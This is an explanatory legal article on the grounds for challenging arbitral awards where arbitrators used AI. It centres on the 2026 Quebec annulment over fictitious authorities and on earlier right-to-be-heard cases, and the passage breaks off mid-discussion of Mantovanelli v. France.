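# What a party needs in order to challenge a binding decision shaped by AI

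## How an arbitral award can be challenged, and where AI enters the process

In arbitration, the parties to a legal dispute agree to have one or more private arbitrators decide it instead of a court. The arbitrators' decision, called the award, binds both sides. Businesses use arbitration heavily in cross-border trade, where neither side wants to sue in the other's home courts, but employers, consumer companies and public bodies use it too.

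Arbitrators have begun to use AI systems for tasks ranging from transcribing hearings to drafting awards. A losing party may ask what part the software played in the result. Whether a court will act on it depends on a short list of grounds for challenging awards, most of which are decades old. The American list dates from 1925 and the main treaty from 1958.

### From the agreement to the award

In principle, an arbitrator has power only over those who have agreed to arbitrate, usually through a clause in a contract signed long before the dispute. According to the International Council for Commercial Arbitration's guide for judges (ICCA, 2024), such a clause obliges the parties to take the disputes it covers to arbitration and stops them from going to court instead. The parties give up a public judge in exchange for a decision-maker they choose, which is why it matters so much later whether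 that person made the decision.

An arbitral tribunal, which may be one person or a panel, makes the award. Its duties depend on the arbitration law in force. The most influential template for such laws is the Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006. More than seventy countries and federal states had taken it up by 2011. Under the Model Law, the tribunal must treat the parties equally and give each a full opportunity to present its case. It must also give them any expert report or evidentiary document on which it may rely. A panel decides by majority. The award must be in writing, signed, and marked with its date and place, and it must give reasons unless the parties have agreed that it need not.

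Every arbitration also has a seat, its legal home, which need not be where the proceedings take place. A tribunal seated in Paris may hear witnesses in Dubai and deliberate by telephone, and the law still treats the award as made in Paris. The choice of seat matters because the power to cancel an award belongs to the courts there.

An award is more final than a trial judgment usually is. Under Article 190 of droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act on Private International Law (PILA)* (1987), the Swiss statute on international arbitration, an award is final once the parties receive it. Most losing parties comply. When one does not, the winner needs a court with power over the loser's assets, which are often in another country.

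The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with 172 member states, deals with that problem. *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (Centre for International Law, 1958) gives the full text. Each member state must recognize foreign awards as binding and enforce them. The winner submits the award and the arbitration agreement, with translations if necessary, and the court enforces the award unless one of seven grounds for refusal applies. Courts refused enforcement on Convention grounds in only around ten percent of the decisions that ICCA has collected over some forty-five years. Those decisions cover only disputes that went to court and were reported, so the refusal rate among all awards is presumably far lower.

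### What a losing party can ask of a court

An appeal asks a higher body to decide the case again, or at least to correct errors of law. Most legal systems do not allow appeals against arbitral awards, with limited exceptions. Section 69 of the English Arbitration Act permits an appeal on a point of law, but the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* that the parties have excluded this right by contract in most international commercial arbitrations in London. Parties can also agree that a second arbitral tribunal will hear appeals from the first, which is common in certain commodity trades.

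In administrative law, "judicial review" means a court's check on whether a public authority acted lawfully. An arbitrator is not a public authority, but American lawyers also use the term for a court's power to confirm, vacate or modify an arbitral award, as in the summary of the Supreme Court case *Hall Street v. Mattel* on FindLaw.

The ordinary remedy is setting aside (annulment or, in the United States, vacatur). The losing party asks the court of the seat, within three months under the Model Law, to cancel the award on one of the listed grounds. The court does not normally go on to decide the dispute, though in French domestic arbitration the court of appeal that annuls an award usually does, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Some courts can also send the case back to the tribunal. Under the Model Law, a court may pause the challenge so that the tribunal can cure the defect.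 An English court must prefer to return the award to the tribunal unless it is satisfied that doing so would be inappropriate. A party that complains of an arbitrator's AI use could therefore end up before the same arbitrator again. To avoid this, it would have to argue that the defect makes it inappropriate for that person to decide the case a second time.

The losing party can raise the Convention's grounds as a defense when the winner tries to collect, before the court of whatever country the winner has chosen. If that court refuses enforcement, the refusal has effect only in that country, and the winner may try elsewhere. Setting aside the award at the seat has wider effect, because courts abroad may refuse to enforce an award that has been annulled there. A party that waits until enforcement can also lose the right to object. ICCA cites a German company that tried to resist enforcement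 in Berlin in 2008, where the court of appeal would not consider its objections because the company had not raised them in annulment proceedings in Ukraine.

Countries differ in how much of this protection the parties can waive. In England they cannot opt out of section 68, which covers serious irregularity, as Tofalides and Arthurs explain in *The right challenge (2)*. In France they can waive annulment, but the loser may still contest enforcement there on the same grounds, according to French Business Law's *Article 1522 of the French Code of civil procedure*. Switzerland allows parties with no home or seat there to waive the right to have an award set aside. If the winner then seeks enforcement in Switzerland, the courts apply the New York Convention by analogy. A foreign company that lost a Swiss arbitration should therefore check its contract for such a waiver before it looks for signs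 of AI use in the award.

### The grounds side by side

The Model Law takes its grounds almost word for word from the New York Convention. The table below compares both with four national laws: section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act, in Justia's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024); section 68 of the English *Arbitration Act 1996* (1996); Article 1520 of the French code, in French Business Law's *Article 1520 of the French Code of civil procedure*; and Article 190 of the Swiss Act. The matches are approximate, especially for the United States and England, which follow their own patterns.

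| Ground | Model Law, Art. 34(2) | New York Convention, Art. V | United States, s. 10(a) | England, s. 68(2) | France, Art. 1520 | Switzerland, Art. 190(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No valid arbitration agreement, or no jurisdiction | (a)(i) | (1)(a) | Nearest: (4), excess of powers | Separate challenge under s. 67 | 1° | (b) |
| No notice, or no chance to present the case | (a)(ii) | (1)(b) | (3), refusal to hear evidence, other prejudicial misbehavior | (a), breach of the tribunal's general duty | 4°, adversarial principle | (d), equal treatment and right to be heard |
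| Decision outside what the parties submitted | (a)(iii) | (1)(c) | (4), excess of powers | (b), excess of powers; (d), failure to deal with all issues | 3°, departure from the mandate | (c), ruling beyond the claims or failure to decide one |
| Wrong tribunal or wrong procedure | (a)(iv) | (1)(d) | Partial: (2), partiality or corruption | (c), procedure | 2°, composition | (a), composition |
| No binding award yet, or annulment or suspension at the seat | None | (1)(e) | None | None | None | None |
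| Subject that the law does not allow arbitrators to decide | (b)(i) | (2)(a) | None | None | No separate ground | No separate ground |
| Conflict with public policy | (b)(ii) | (2)(b) | Nearest: (1), corruption, fraud or undue means | (g), fraud or public policy | 5°, international public policy | (e) |

Public policy here means the fundamental principles of a legal system, and its content can differ between courts. The mandate is the power that the parties gave the arbitrator. The French version of that ground covers any failure to conform to the *mission*, not only decisions on the wrong subject. A decree of August 2026 changes much of France's arbitration procedure from January 1, 2027, but it leaves the French list of grounds in place, since Article 1520 is not among the amended provisions in the Ministère de la Justice's *Circulaire de présentation du décret n° 2026-741 du 6 août 2026*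 (2026).

England has one ground that the others lack, section 68(2)(i), which covers an irregularity that the tribunal itself admits. An arbitrator who admits careless AI use may therefore supply the ground for the challenge. The applicant must still satisfy the court that the irregularity caused, or will cause, substantial injustice.

Three of the rows fit AI most naturally: the chance to present a case, the mandate and public policy. Other routes are possible. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court became the first court to annul an award over an arbitrator's AI use. It acted under a provision on arbitral procedure that Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* compares to Article V(1)(d) of the Convention.

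### No second look at the merits, and the burden on the challenger

A court hearing a challenge does not decide whether the tribunal was right. ICCA tells judges that they may not substitute their own decision for the tribunal's, even if the arbitrators got the facts or the law wrong. According to Daily Jus, Fabienne Schaller, a former judge of the Paris Court of Appeal, has likewise said that French annulment proceedings are not an appeal. Chambers' *International Arbitration 2025* (2025) describes the Swiss Federal Tribunal as examining the merits only when it must do so to review jurisdiction or substantive public policy. In the United States, a court "must" confirm an award unless a statutory exception applies.

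Because of this rule, a party that suspects AI cannot challenge an award simply for being wrong. Suppose a tool misreads a delivery schedule and the arbitrator adopts the mistake. A tired human might have made the same error, and an ordinary mistake of fact is not enough under any of the laws in the table. The party could instead argue that the tribunal took the date from a source the party never had a chance to answer, or that the arbitrator did not decide the point at all. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, doubts that even a fictitious legal citation would be enough on its own in an American court, Bloomberg Government reported in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

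The challenger also carries the burden of proof. Under both the Model Law and the Convention, a court may act on the grounds about agreement, hearing, scope and procedure only if the party attacking the award "furnishes proof". Pieter Sanders, a Dutch delegate at the 1958 conference, recalled in a foreword to the ICCA guide that the drafters cut the grounds to seven and moved the burden onto the party opposing enforcement. On its own initiative, a court may raise only public policy and whether the law allows the subject to be arbitrated, and in practice the losing party raises those too.

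Courts also read the grounds narrowly. Some will enforce an award even after the loser has proved a ground, if the defect was minor, because the English text provides that a court "may" refuse. Penningtons' *Challenging arbitration awards* quotes a report by the committee behind the English Act, which described section 68 as a "long-stop" for extreme cases. Successful challenges under that section have been rare. In Switzerland, the Federal Tribunal has upheld about 93 percent of the awards before it, according to a 2021 study cited by The Global Legal Post. These figures are only a baseline and don't predict how AI-related challenges will fare, because they cover challenges of every kind and most have nothing to do with AI. They do suggest that a court will do little on suspicion alone.

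### What arbitrators use AI for

Some of the tasks given to AI in arbitration are clerical, such as transcribing hearings and translating exhibits and testimony. JAMS, a large American arbitration provider, offers an AI service that produces draft transcripts in real time. Errors in this work can matter, since a transcript that omits a "not" can change the meaning of a witness's testimony, but the parties can usually check the output against the original.

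The American Arbitration Association (AAA) promotes tools that analyze thousands of documents and summarize the evidence, Bloomberg Government reported. An arbitrator who works from such a summary sees the evidence in the order and with the emphasis that the software gave it. A research tool can look for law that neither party cited. An arbitrator can also give the tool a finished draft and ask for supporting authorities, or have the tool write the draft. Some software also proposes an outcome. The AAA's "AI Arbitrator" drafts a recommended award in low-value construction disputes decided on documents alone, and a human arbitrator reviews it before issuing the final award.

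It is hard to establish how often arbitrators do each of these things. Sarah Reynolds, a partner at the law firm Kaplan & Grady, told Bloomberg Government that the extent is unclear because arbitration is confidential. Surveys of the profession rely on self-reporting. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (September 2026), a study with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who do not. The association promotes its own AI tools, and a finding about attitudes does not show a losing party how likely it is that AI was used in making its award. The most frequent users may be the least inclined to check AI output because they trust it more, but they may also trust it because they have checked it and found few mistakes.

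Indirect evidence suggests that the practice has spread. Mayer Brown counts five bodies that have issued guidelines on AI in arbitration, including the AAA's international division and institutions in Stockholm, Vienna and China.

### Use, reliance and delegation

The same AI tool can have no effect on an award or determine its outcome, depending on how the arbitrator uses the output. For example, in a dispute over turbine parts that arrived late, the supplier might argue in its defense that the buyer complained too late.

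AI use, the broadest term, means that a system performed some task for the arbitrator, whether or not its output affected the decision. In the turbine case, software transcribes the hearing, and the arbitrator checks the doubtful passages against the recording and bases the decision on the testimony.

Reliance means that the arbitrator used something the system produced as a reason for the decision. Here the arbitrator asks a research tool about notice periods, gets a court ruling that neither party had mentioned, and rejects the buyer's claim because of that ruling.

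In delegation, the system's output replaces the arbitrator's own judgment. For example, the arbitrator uploads the case file, asks the system who should win, and signs the decision it produces.

Each of these has different legal consequences. The use of AI alone gives a losing party very little basis for a challenge. The party can argue that its right to be heard was violated if the tribunal relied on material the parties never saw, or that the tribunal did not comply with its mandate if it delegated its decision-making. Mayer Brown groups the possible challenges under French law in a similar way. Reliance on AI may give no ground for challenge if the tool merely misstated a document already in evidence, because the buyer had a chance to address that document and the error looks like a mistake of fact.

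Real cases will be less clear-cut than the turbine dispute. An arbitrator who reads an AI's draft closely and agrees with every line has at least relied on it. Whether the arbitrator also delegated the decision depends on how much thought they gave the draft before agreeing with it. The Quebec arbitrator maintained that he had written the award himself and used the tool only to add authorities, but the court found that he had delegated his decision-making.

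Answering such questions requires facts about how the tribunal worked, but tribunals do much of their work in private. The parties attend the hearing and see the exhibits, but they do not see what the arbitrator later types into a chatbot. The award must normally contain reasons, but the Model Law's rules on the form of an award do not require the arbitrator to say what tools were used to produce them. The AAA's guidance calls for arbitrators to disclose their use of AI, which helps only if they follow it. In Quebec, the applicants had a clue in the award itself, because the authorities it cited did not exist. An arbitrator who checks the citations before signing removes that clue, even if the arbitrator relied on software for most of the decision, and the losing party must still provide proof.

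## The first award annulled because an arbitrator used AI

The award the Quebec court annulled in April 2026 arose from a dispute over fees, and its outcome depended on a late notice. Justice Martin Sheehan describes the dispute in the Quebec Superior Court's judgment, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). The judgment is in French and the English translation is unofficial, so the French text governs where the exact wording matters.

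### A claim that came too late

Centre de Santé Osman, a private company, houses adults on behalf of Quebec's public health system. In August 2019 it signed two agreements with a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. According to the notice of dispute, the first resident did not arrive until July 2022, and the authority paid nothing before then, even though Osman had places available. The unpaid amount was an estimated 1,225,000 Canadian dollars.

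Osman's agreements incorporated a national agreement that ARIHQ, a nonprofit association of such providers, had signed with the health minister in 2018. If informal talks failed, the provider or the association had to give the authority written notice of the dispute within 90 days. Only a written agreement between the authority and the association could extend that period. If the dispute went to arbitration, the parties had to jointly choose a sole arbitrator from a list of ten names.

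The authority refused to pay in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. ARIHQ sent the notice on August 1, 2024, nearly three years later. The authority replied that the deadline had long passed and asked the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, to dismiss the claim for that reason alone. He heard both sides for half a day on July 7, 2025, and dismissed the claim on August 8 without having to decide whether the authority owed Osman anything.

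Osman and ARIHQ had a serious argument against the deadline. Quebec's Civil Code gives a party three years to sue for breach of contract, and article 2884 forbids parties from agreeing on a different limitation period (the time within which a claim must go to court). Jeanniot answered that the 90-day clause was a condition for bringing a claim, not a limitation period, and that two institutions had negotiated it for speed and stability. He called it a forfeiture clause (*clause de déchéance*) and cited five authorities in support.

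### Five authorities that did not exist

| Source cited in the award | What the arbitrator cited it for | What the applicants' evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand on limitation and forfeiture | Limitation is a matter of public policy, forfeiture one of contractual freedom | No trace of the article |
| *Ville de Montréal c. Syndicat des cols bleus regroupés de Montréal*, Court of Appeal, 2005 | Forfeiture clauses are valid if they are clear and reasonable | The reference number belongs to another case |
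| *Groleau et Groupe Pages Jaunes*, Superior Court, 2011 | Contractual forfeiture is lawful and distinct from limitation | The reference number belongs to another case |
| *Tremblay c. Commission scolaire de la Jonquière*, Court of Appeal, 2002 | A time-bar clause is not a statutory limitation period | The reference number belongs to another case |
| *Arbitrage CHU Ste-Justine*, an arbitral award, 2018 | An arbitrator had accepted a 30-day contractual limit | No such award |

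The applicants found this out without needing access to the arbitrator's computer. They looked up the reference numbers of the three court rulings, and each led to a real decision on an unrelated subject, which Osman filed as an exhibit. Osman also produced a letter from SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirming that the arbitral award did not exist. The authority objected to the letter as hearsay but later dropped the objection.

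A real labor tribunal ruling has a similar number, but the 30-day limit in that case came from the Labour Code, not from a contract. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, counts this ruling as a sixth authority. The award's footnote cites only the fictitious ruling.

### What became of the three grounds

Osman and ARIHQ applied for annulment in early November 2025, near the end of the three months that Quebec law allows. They initially raised three grounds.

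They withdrew the first, the right to be heard, at the hearing in March 2026. Sheehan mentions this in a footnote and gives no reason. The court therefore did not rule on whether an arbitrator denies the parties the right to be heard by relying on authorities they never saw.

The public policy ground failed. The applicants argued that the award enforced a deadline that the Civil Code forbids. Sheehan replied that a mistake of law, even about a rule of public policy, is not enough for annulment. A court asks whether the award's outcome, not its reasoning, is irreconcilable with fundamental principles. This outcome was not, since in 2012 the Quebec Court of Appeal had upheld a construction contract that required a contractor to give notice of a claim within 120 days. Commercial Litigation Blog calls the conclusion that agreed deadlines should be enforced "relatively unremarkable".

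Sheehan did disagree with Jeanniot's description of the 90-day clause as a forfeiture period, which, he wrote, has to come from a statute. Jeanniot had thus cited invented authorities for a doubtful proposition, although a real case he did not rely on supported his conclusion.

The third ground, breach of the agreed procedure, succeeded. The authority pointed out that Quebec's code does not list AI use as a ground for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but he held that any serious breach of the agreed procedure, whether at the hearing or during deliberations, can justify annulment if it calls the integrity of the arbitration into question.

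Sheehan derived the arbitrator's duty from general considerations, without pointing to any term about AI in the parties' agreement. First, the parties had chosen this arbitrator and could expect him to decide the case himself. Writing the reasons is part of deciding because, as the Court of Appeal had remarked in an earlier case, people often discover that a first impression is wrong when they try to justify it. Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, which the Court of Appeal had explained as a way to ensure that an award reflects only the arbitrators' opinion. Finally, Sheehan cited the need for public confidence in arbitration. He concluded that the chosen arbitrator must write the decision without delegating it to third parties. The decision-maker may still use researchers, clerks and help with translation or citations, so long as he or she keeps responsibility for the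 text.

Sheehan found the same rule for judges in the Canadian Judicial Council's September 2024 guidelines, which forbid judges from delegating decision-making power to a computer program. Vernier (2026) reported in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* that the Council has since updated the guidelines and sorted uses of AI into permitted, limited and forbidden.

The judge's list of the general dangers of AI is the weakest part of the judgment. He says that computer programs follow programmed logic to a predetermined result, then describes AI as statistical in the next item. But the outcome does not depend on the list.

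The ruling rests on what the parties agreed, so a different agreement could change the result. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* concludes that parties who expressly ask for an AI system to decide will have very little room to have the award annulled on this ground.

### From invented citations to delegation

A rule against delegation does not show that Jeanniot delegated anything. The judgment mentions no drafts, no record of his exchanges with any software, and no evidence from the arbitrator himself. Sheehan had the award and the results of the applicants' searches, and he reasoned from those roughly as follows:

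1. The authorities are fictitious.
2. Their likely source is generative AI, which can produce false references that look real (hallucinated authorities).
3. They are the only case law and scholarship on which the arbitrator based his own analysis. The other cases in the award appear where he summarizes the parties' arguments.
4. Therefore the arbitrator's authority was delegated and, in the French, he "a abdiqué à son rôle de revoir le résultat" (abdicated his role of reviewing the result).

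The first premise is well supported. The authority argued that, without an expert, the court should not find that the sources were fictitious or that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan replied that the civil standard is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, and that the reference numbers had already proved that the decisions did not exist.

This fully addresses whether the sources exist but is weaker evidence that AI was used. Sheehan offers no separate proof of that and simply calls the references "hallucinées". The finding was still reasonable, because a person can misremember a case name or mistype a number but is unlikely to invent by accident an article, three judgments and an award that all support the same position. An expert would probably have added little.

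Anyone with a copy of the award can check the third premise, but it is narrower than it may seem. The invented sources were the arbitrator's only authorities, though he also relied on the parties' bargaining position and the purpose of the deadline. However, the main issue was whether the law allowed such a clause, and authorities matter a great deal on that issue.

The inference from these premises to the conclusion is weak. Invented citations show that a tool supplied citations and that nobody checked them, but not what else the tool supplied. The arbitrator could have asked a chatbot to decide the case, or he could have written the decision himself and then used a chatbot to find support for it.

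Several commentators overlook this gap in the evidence. Gowling WLG write that the arbitrator ended up "fully delegating" the decision, since every authority in his analysis was either fictitious or irrelevant. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz, in *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co*, finds that the number of hallucinations left no doubt about the delegation. Appleton, in *The Arbitrator's Mandate Is Older Than AI*, argues that the court merely applied a decades-old rule, familiar from disputes over the role of tribunal secretaries, to a new kind of delegate. Appleton may well be right about the rule, but also states as fact that the AI system supplied the substantive reasoning, which the evidence left open.

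Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* also treats the case as one of delegation. It argues that invented citations may justify lifting the secrecy of deliberations and making the decision-maker explain how they used AI, including the prompts they typed. Sheehan did not do this, though the prompts would probably have shown whether Jeanniot asked the AI to decide the case or only to supply footnotes.

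### The arbitrator's account

Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, in a statement that Mayer Brown quotes, that he had written the award himself. He said he based the draft on his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and used a legal AI tool only afterwards, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked the authorities the tool gave him and said he had trusted the service in good faith.

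Jeanniot's statement confirms the second premise, so Sheehan was right about the source of the citations, even without an expert. Jeanniot also concedes that nobody checked them, but he disputes the delegation. He was not under oath and has an obvious interest in this account, though no published evidence contradicts it outright.

The invented material appears in the body of the award as well as in the footnotes. Jeanniot quotes two sentences from the article that does not exist and describes Court of Appeal rulings that were never given. If he used the tool only after finishing a draft, its output led him to add passages of legal argument as well as references. But the argument from the contract and its purpose would read much the same without the invented sources, so he may have reached his conclusion before he opened the tool.

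Suppose the arbitrator had already made up his mind when he used AI to find supporting cases. Sheehan's own rule allows help with research and citations. An arbitrator who reaches a decision and then sends a clerk to find cases that support it has not let the clerk decide, even if the clerk invented the cases. On these facts, the arbitrator failed to verify the citations, and it would be a stretch to call that delegation.

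The arbitrator arguably delegated a smaller task, establishing what the law was, because the award depended on a legal issue and he presented the tool's output as the law. But if that counts as delegation, so does every unchecked citation, and the word would no longer distinguish carelessness from leaving the decision to someone or something else.

A failure to verify could probably have supported the annulment by itself. If writing reasons is a way to test a decision, looking for authorities is part of the test. An arbitrator who searched for rulings on contractual forfeiture and found none would have had reason to reconsider, but the tool's output made the decision appear to have passed that test.

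Sheehan's remarks about the effect of the breach fit this line better than the idea of delegation. He wrote that because the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, a party could reasonably think that closer checking would have led the arbitrator to revisit his position, which implies that he held one. Wolters Kluwer also links the outcome to the failure to verify.

The arbitrator's failure to check citations is a better basis for the judgment than delegation to AI. It is also more useful to a losing party, because it can be visible in the award, while delegation usually isn't and an arbitrator can deny it.

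### Effect on the result, and cases that would come out differently

Sheehan deals with the effect on the result in two short paragraphs. In the first he considers what a party "peut raisonnablement penser" (may reasonably think). In the second he concludes that the breach "a probablement eu un impact important sur le résultat" (probably had a significant impact on the result), but a reasonable suspicion of such an impact does not make it probable.

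Sheehan's judgment contains evidence on both sides of whether the breach changed the result. The 2012 ruling on the 120-day notice suggests that proper research might have led Jeanniot to the same result with better support. But another arbitrator had reached a different result in a dispute that raised the same issue, so the outcome was not certain. Sheehan discusses both decisions under public policy and does not return to them when he considers the breach's effect. Together they show that the breach could have changed the result, but they do little to show that it probably did.

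Sheehan limited the ruling, saying that not every award that cites wrong references or that an arbitrator drafted with AI should be annulled. The use of AI may have been minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court has to weigh the nature of the breach, the harm to the integrity of the procedure and the effect on the award. Sheehan also distinguished the federal immigration cases that the authority cited, because the evidence in them showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision.

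These limits leave it unclear how much the outcome depended on every authority being false. If two of the five authorities had been genuine and relevant, the third premise would have failed, even if the arbitrator had used the tool in the same way. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how much reliance is too much, and how anyone could tell without hallucinations. The judgment gives factors for deciding how much is too much, but no method for detecting it when there are no hallucinations.

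Sheehan also left open whether a decision could survive a similar breach on an appeal, or on judicial review of a public body, if it contained no error or was reasonable. An award that no court can correct would then be easier to overturn than a decision under full appeal. This makes sense because an appeal court can work out the right answer and uphold the decision on better reasons. If a court may not examine the merits and can't trust the arbitrator's reasoning, it has no other reasoning on which to uphold the award.

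Sheehan annulled the award, ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, and awarded costs. Osman can therefore argue about the deadline again, and the authority can cite the 2012 ruling in response. As of early December 2026, there were no published reports of an appeal or of another court following the judgment, though an unreported appeal could be pending.

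## The right to be heard when AI adds something the parties never saw

The applicants in Quebec withdrew their argument about the right to be heard, so older cases are the best guide to whether a tribunal breaches that right by relying on AI output the parties never saw. Arbitrators made private inquiries, borrowed text and came up with their own theories long before they used AI, and courts have had to decide when this is unfair to the losing party.

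### What the right contains

A party must have notice of the proceedings and of the case against it, and a chance to present its own case and answer adverse material. The tribunal must also consider the party's main arguments, since presenting them achieves little otherwise.

AI mostly threatens the last two parts of the right. An arbitrator who consults a chatbot after the hearing has usually already notified both sides and let them speak. But the tool may add something to the decision or leave out something that a party said.

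In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *DJP and others v DJO* (2025), Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon wrote that an adjudicator must apply his or her mind to the arguments that are live in the dispute. He added that the adjudicator must not decide on a basis that the parties neither submitted nor contemplated without first giving them an opportunity to address it. Lawyers often call a breach of this second duty a surprise decision.

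A losing party that wants to apply the right to AI could argue as follows:

1. A party is entitled to comment on material that could affect the outcome.
2. The AI system's output contained such material.
3. The tribunal did not disclose it in time for the party to comment.
4. Therefore the tribunal denied the party its right to be heard.

This argument depends very little on the technology. The same argument succeeded in an English case in 2018, where the material the parties had not seen came from a contact at the Football Association rather than an AI system.

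### An arbitrator's private questions

The High Court of Justice case *Fleetwood Wanderers Ltd (t/a Fleetwood Town Football Club) v AFC Fylde Ltd* (2018) concerned a footballer who joined Fleetwood while under contract to Fylde. Fylde claimed compensation from Fleetwood, partly under Article 17 of the transfer regulations of FIFA, football's world governing body. That article makes a player's new club jointly liable if the player ended the old contract without just cause. It bound the two English clubs only if the Football Association (FA) had brought it into its own rules.

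The hearing ended on June 22, 2017. On July 17 the arbitrator, Craig Moore, emailed a manager at the FA. He explained the problem, suggested that a general clause in the FA's rules arguably brought in all of FIFA's rules, and asked for comments. In a second email he said he did not expect an answer to the legal questions, since he would have to resolve them himself. The manager replied on July 21 that, as he understood it, the relevant part of Article 17 applied only to international transfers. Moore wrote back that he would have to reconsider. Three days later he issued an award holding Fleetwood liable under Article 17.

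Fleetwood went to court on other grounds, which the judge later called misconceived. It learned of the emails only in October, when the FA's solicitors sent them to both clubs. Judge Halliwell held that Moore had breached his duty of fairness by seeking and obtaining information without sharing it with the parties or letting them respond.

Moore's emails look a lot like prompts. In them he gave background and a tentative answer, and asked for comments. He clearly did not delegate the decision, since he told the FA that it was his to make and then made it. A party can therefore win on this ground even if it accepts an account like Jeanniot's, in which the arbitrator reached his own conclusion and the tool only helped.

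The manager's answer favored Fleetwood, but Moore found against Fleetwood anyway. Fleetwood lost the chance to build on that answer by looking for evidence, as it later did for the court, that the FA had considered Article 17 and chosen not to adopt it. By the same logic, an arbitrator who asks a chatbot a question and rejects the answer could still be in breach, at least if the exchange raised a point on which the parties had more to say. The first premise can therefore cover material that the tribunal considered but did not adopt.

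Halliwell sent the Article 17 issue back to Moore and left the rest of the award alone. Nobody had suggested bias, and the parties could now comment on the emails.

### Reasoning that neither side put forward

*P v D*, an English case from 2019, shows that "material" in the second premise can mean a theory built entirely from evidence both sides have seen, as well as documents and facts.

D had lent money to P and wanted it back. P argued that D had agreed, at a meeting in August 2015, not to demand repayment before January 2020. The arbitrators decided that D had to wait only until January 2018. They found that the parties had not agreed on 2020 and had, at most, assumed that such an extension would form part of a wider package. D had never argued the point about a package. D's advocate had also barely questioned P's main witness, Mr. E, about the meeting, even after the chairman pointed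 out the omission.

The judge, Sir Michael Burton, accepted both of P's complaints: that the tribunal had rejected Mr. E's evidence although nobody had properly challenged it in cross-examination, and that it had relied on a theory nobody had argued. In *P v D and the dangers of failing to cross-examine witnesses*, Toms does not object to the ruling on the unargued theory but questions the one on cross-examination. The advocate had at least called Mr. E's account "nonsense", and Mr. E had described the meeting in two written statements.

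Morrison Foerster (2019) adds that the English rule on cross-examination fits poorly with international arbitration, where written statements are commonly a witness's main evidence and witnesses are questioned only if a party requests it. The courts have since shown some flexibility. Covington's *English Court Provides Guidance on Cross-Examination in London-Seated Arbitrations* (2023) reports that in *BPY v MXV* the Commercial Court dismissed a challenge and supported the tribunal's discretion over procedure. A party complaining about AI should therefore base its challenge on a theory the parties had no chance to argue, rather than on a lack of cross-examination.

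Suppose an arbitrator asks a language model whether the parties in *P v D* reached an agreement. The model may well propose something between agreement and no agreement, such as a conditional promise, because that fits the testimony of both witnesses. The record contains every fact behind the proposal but not the proposal itself. If the arbitrator adopts it without telling the parties, P has the same complaint it had against the three human arbitrators who thought of it themselves.

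The right to be heard is therefore an attractive ground for a party with little information. P needed only the award and a record of what each side had argued. P did not have to show where the idea came from, so a party in the same position would not have to prove AI use.

### An award built from other awards

In *DJP v DJO*, the Singapore court had much stronger evidence of where the tribunal's reasoning came from. The respondent, which managed a network of Indian freight railways, faced three arbitrations over who should pay for a rise in the minimum wage. The same arbitrator presided over all three, with different colleagues. At least 212 of the third award's 451 paragraphs came from the first two awards.

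The copying was evident in the award, which quoted a price-adjustment clause from another contract and applied Indian arbitration law to interest and costs, although the seat was Singapore. It referred to calculations by the respondent that the respondent had never put forward in that arbitration. It also cited about 60 authorities that neither side had mentioned.

The winning contractors defended the copying as a "short cut" to writing up a decision the tribunal had properly reached. They argued that each error was harmless and that the tribunal had written 169 paragraphs afresh. The court refused to consider the errors one by one because the respondent's complaint was about the whole process and the errors were evidence of it. It held that the tribunal had breached the fair hearing rule by drawing so heavily on material the parties had no chance to address. It also found apparent bias,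 because a fair-minded observer would suspect that the president had been influenced by his earlier decisions. In May 2025, the Singapore International Commercial Court set aside another award over the same wage increase in *DOI v DOJ*, again for prejudgment.

An arbitrator who has AI write the first draft might offer the same "short cut" defense. Menon answered that the earlier awards could anchor the tribunal, meaning it might stick to an existing conclusion without analyzing the case afresh. An AI draft could have a similar effect. But the president had already ruled against the same respondent twice, which is a good reason to suspect a closed mind, and that reason is absent when an arbitrator reads an AI draft before ruling on anything.

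The fair hearing part of the judgment applies better to AI. Menon wrote that a tribunal is presumptively in breach if it bases its decision on material the parties could not access, subject to materiality and prejudice. In his view, copying from a textbook without attribution may be unprofessional, but a party would find it harder to show prejudice. Copying from a confidential award is worse because outsiders cannot read it. AI output falls somewhere between the two. Much of it may be available in some public source, but the parties cannot see the particular text that the arbitrator read.

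A further problem arises if only one member of a panel uses the tool. Menon held that each arbitrator should have the same access to the material they use to decide the case. If only one of them consults outside material that appears to have influenced the outcome, that may itself be grounds for a challenge. A presiding arbitrator who runs the case file through a chatbot should therefore tell the other two, regardless of what the parties know.

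English law also requires a party to prove substantial injustice. According to the summary in *Republic of Kosovo v ContourGlobal Kosovo LLC*, the party must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different view, and a significantly different outcome, if the party had been able to address the point.

### Disclosure that comes too late

The third premise fails if the tribunal showed the parties the output and let them comment. But the parties must see the output early enough for their comments to matter, as the European Court of Human Rights held in *Case of Mantovanelli v. France* (1997).

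Jocelyne Mantovanelli, aged 20, went into hospital with an infected thumb in 1981 and died of hepatitis the next year, after eleven anesthetics. Her parents blamed halothane, one of the drugs used, and sued the hospital. The court appointed an expert, who interviewed five of the hospital's staff, including the surgeon and the anesthetist from the last operation. He did not tell the parents when the interviews would take place, although French law required him to. His report cleared the hospital. The parents received a copy and asked for a new report, but the French courts refused and dismissed the claim.

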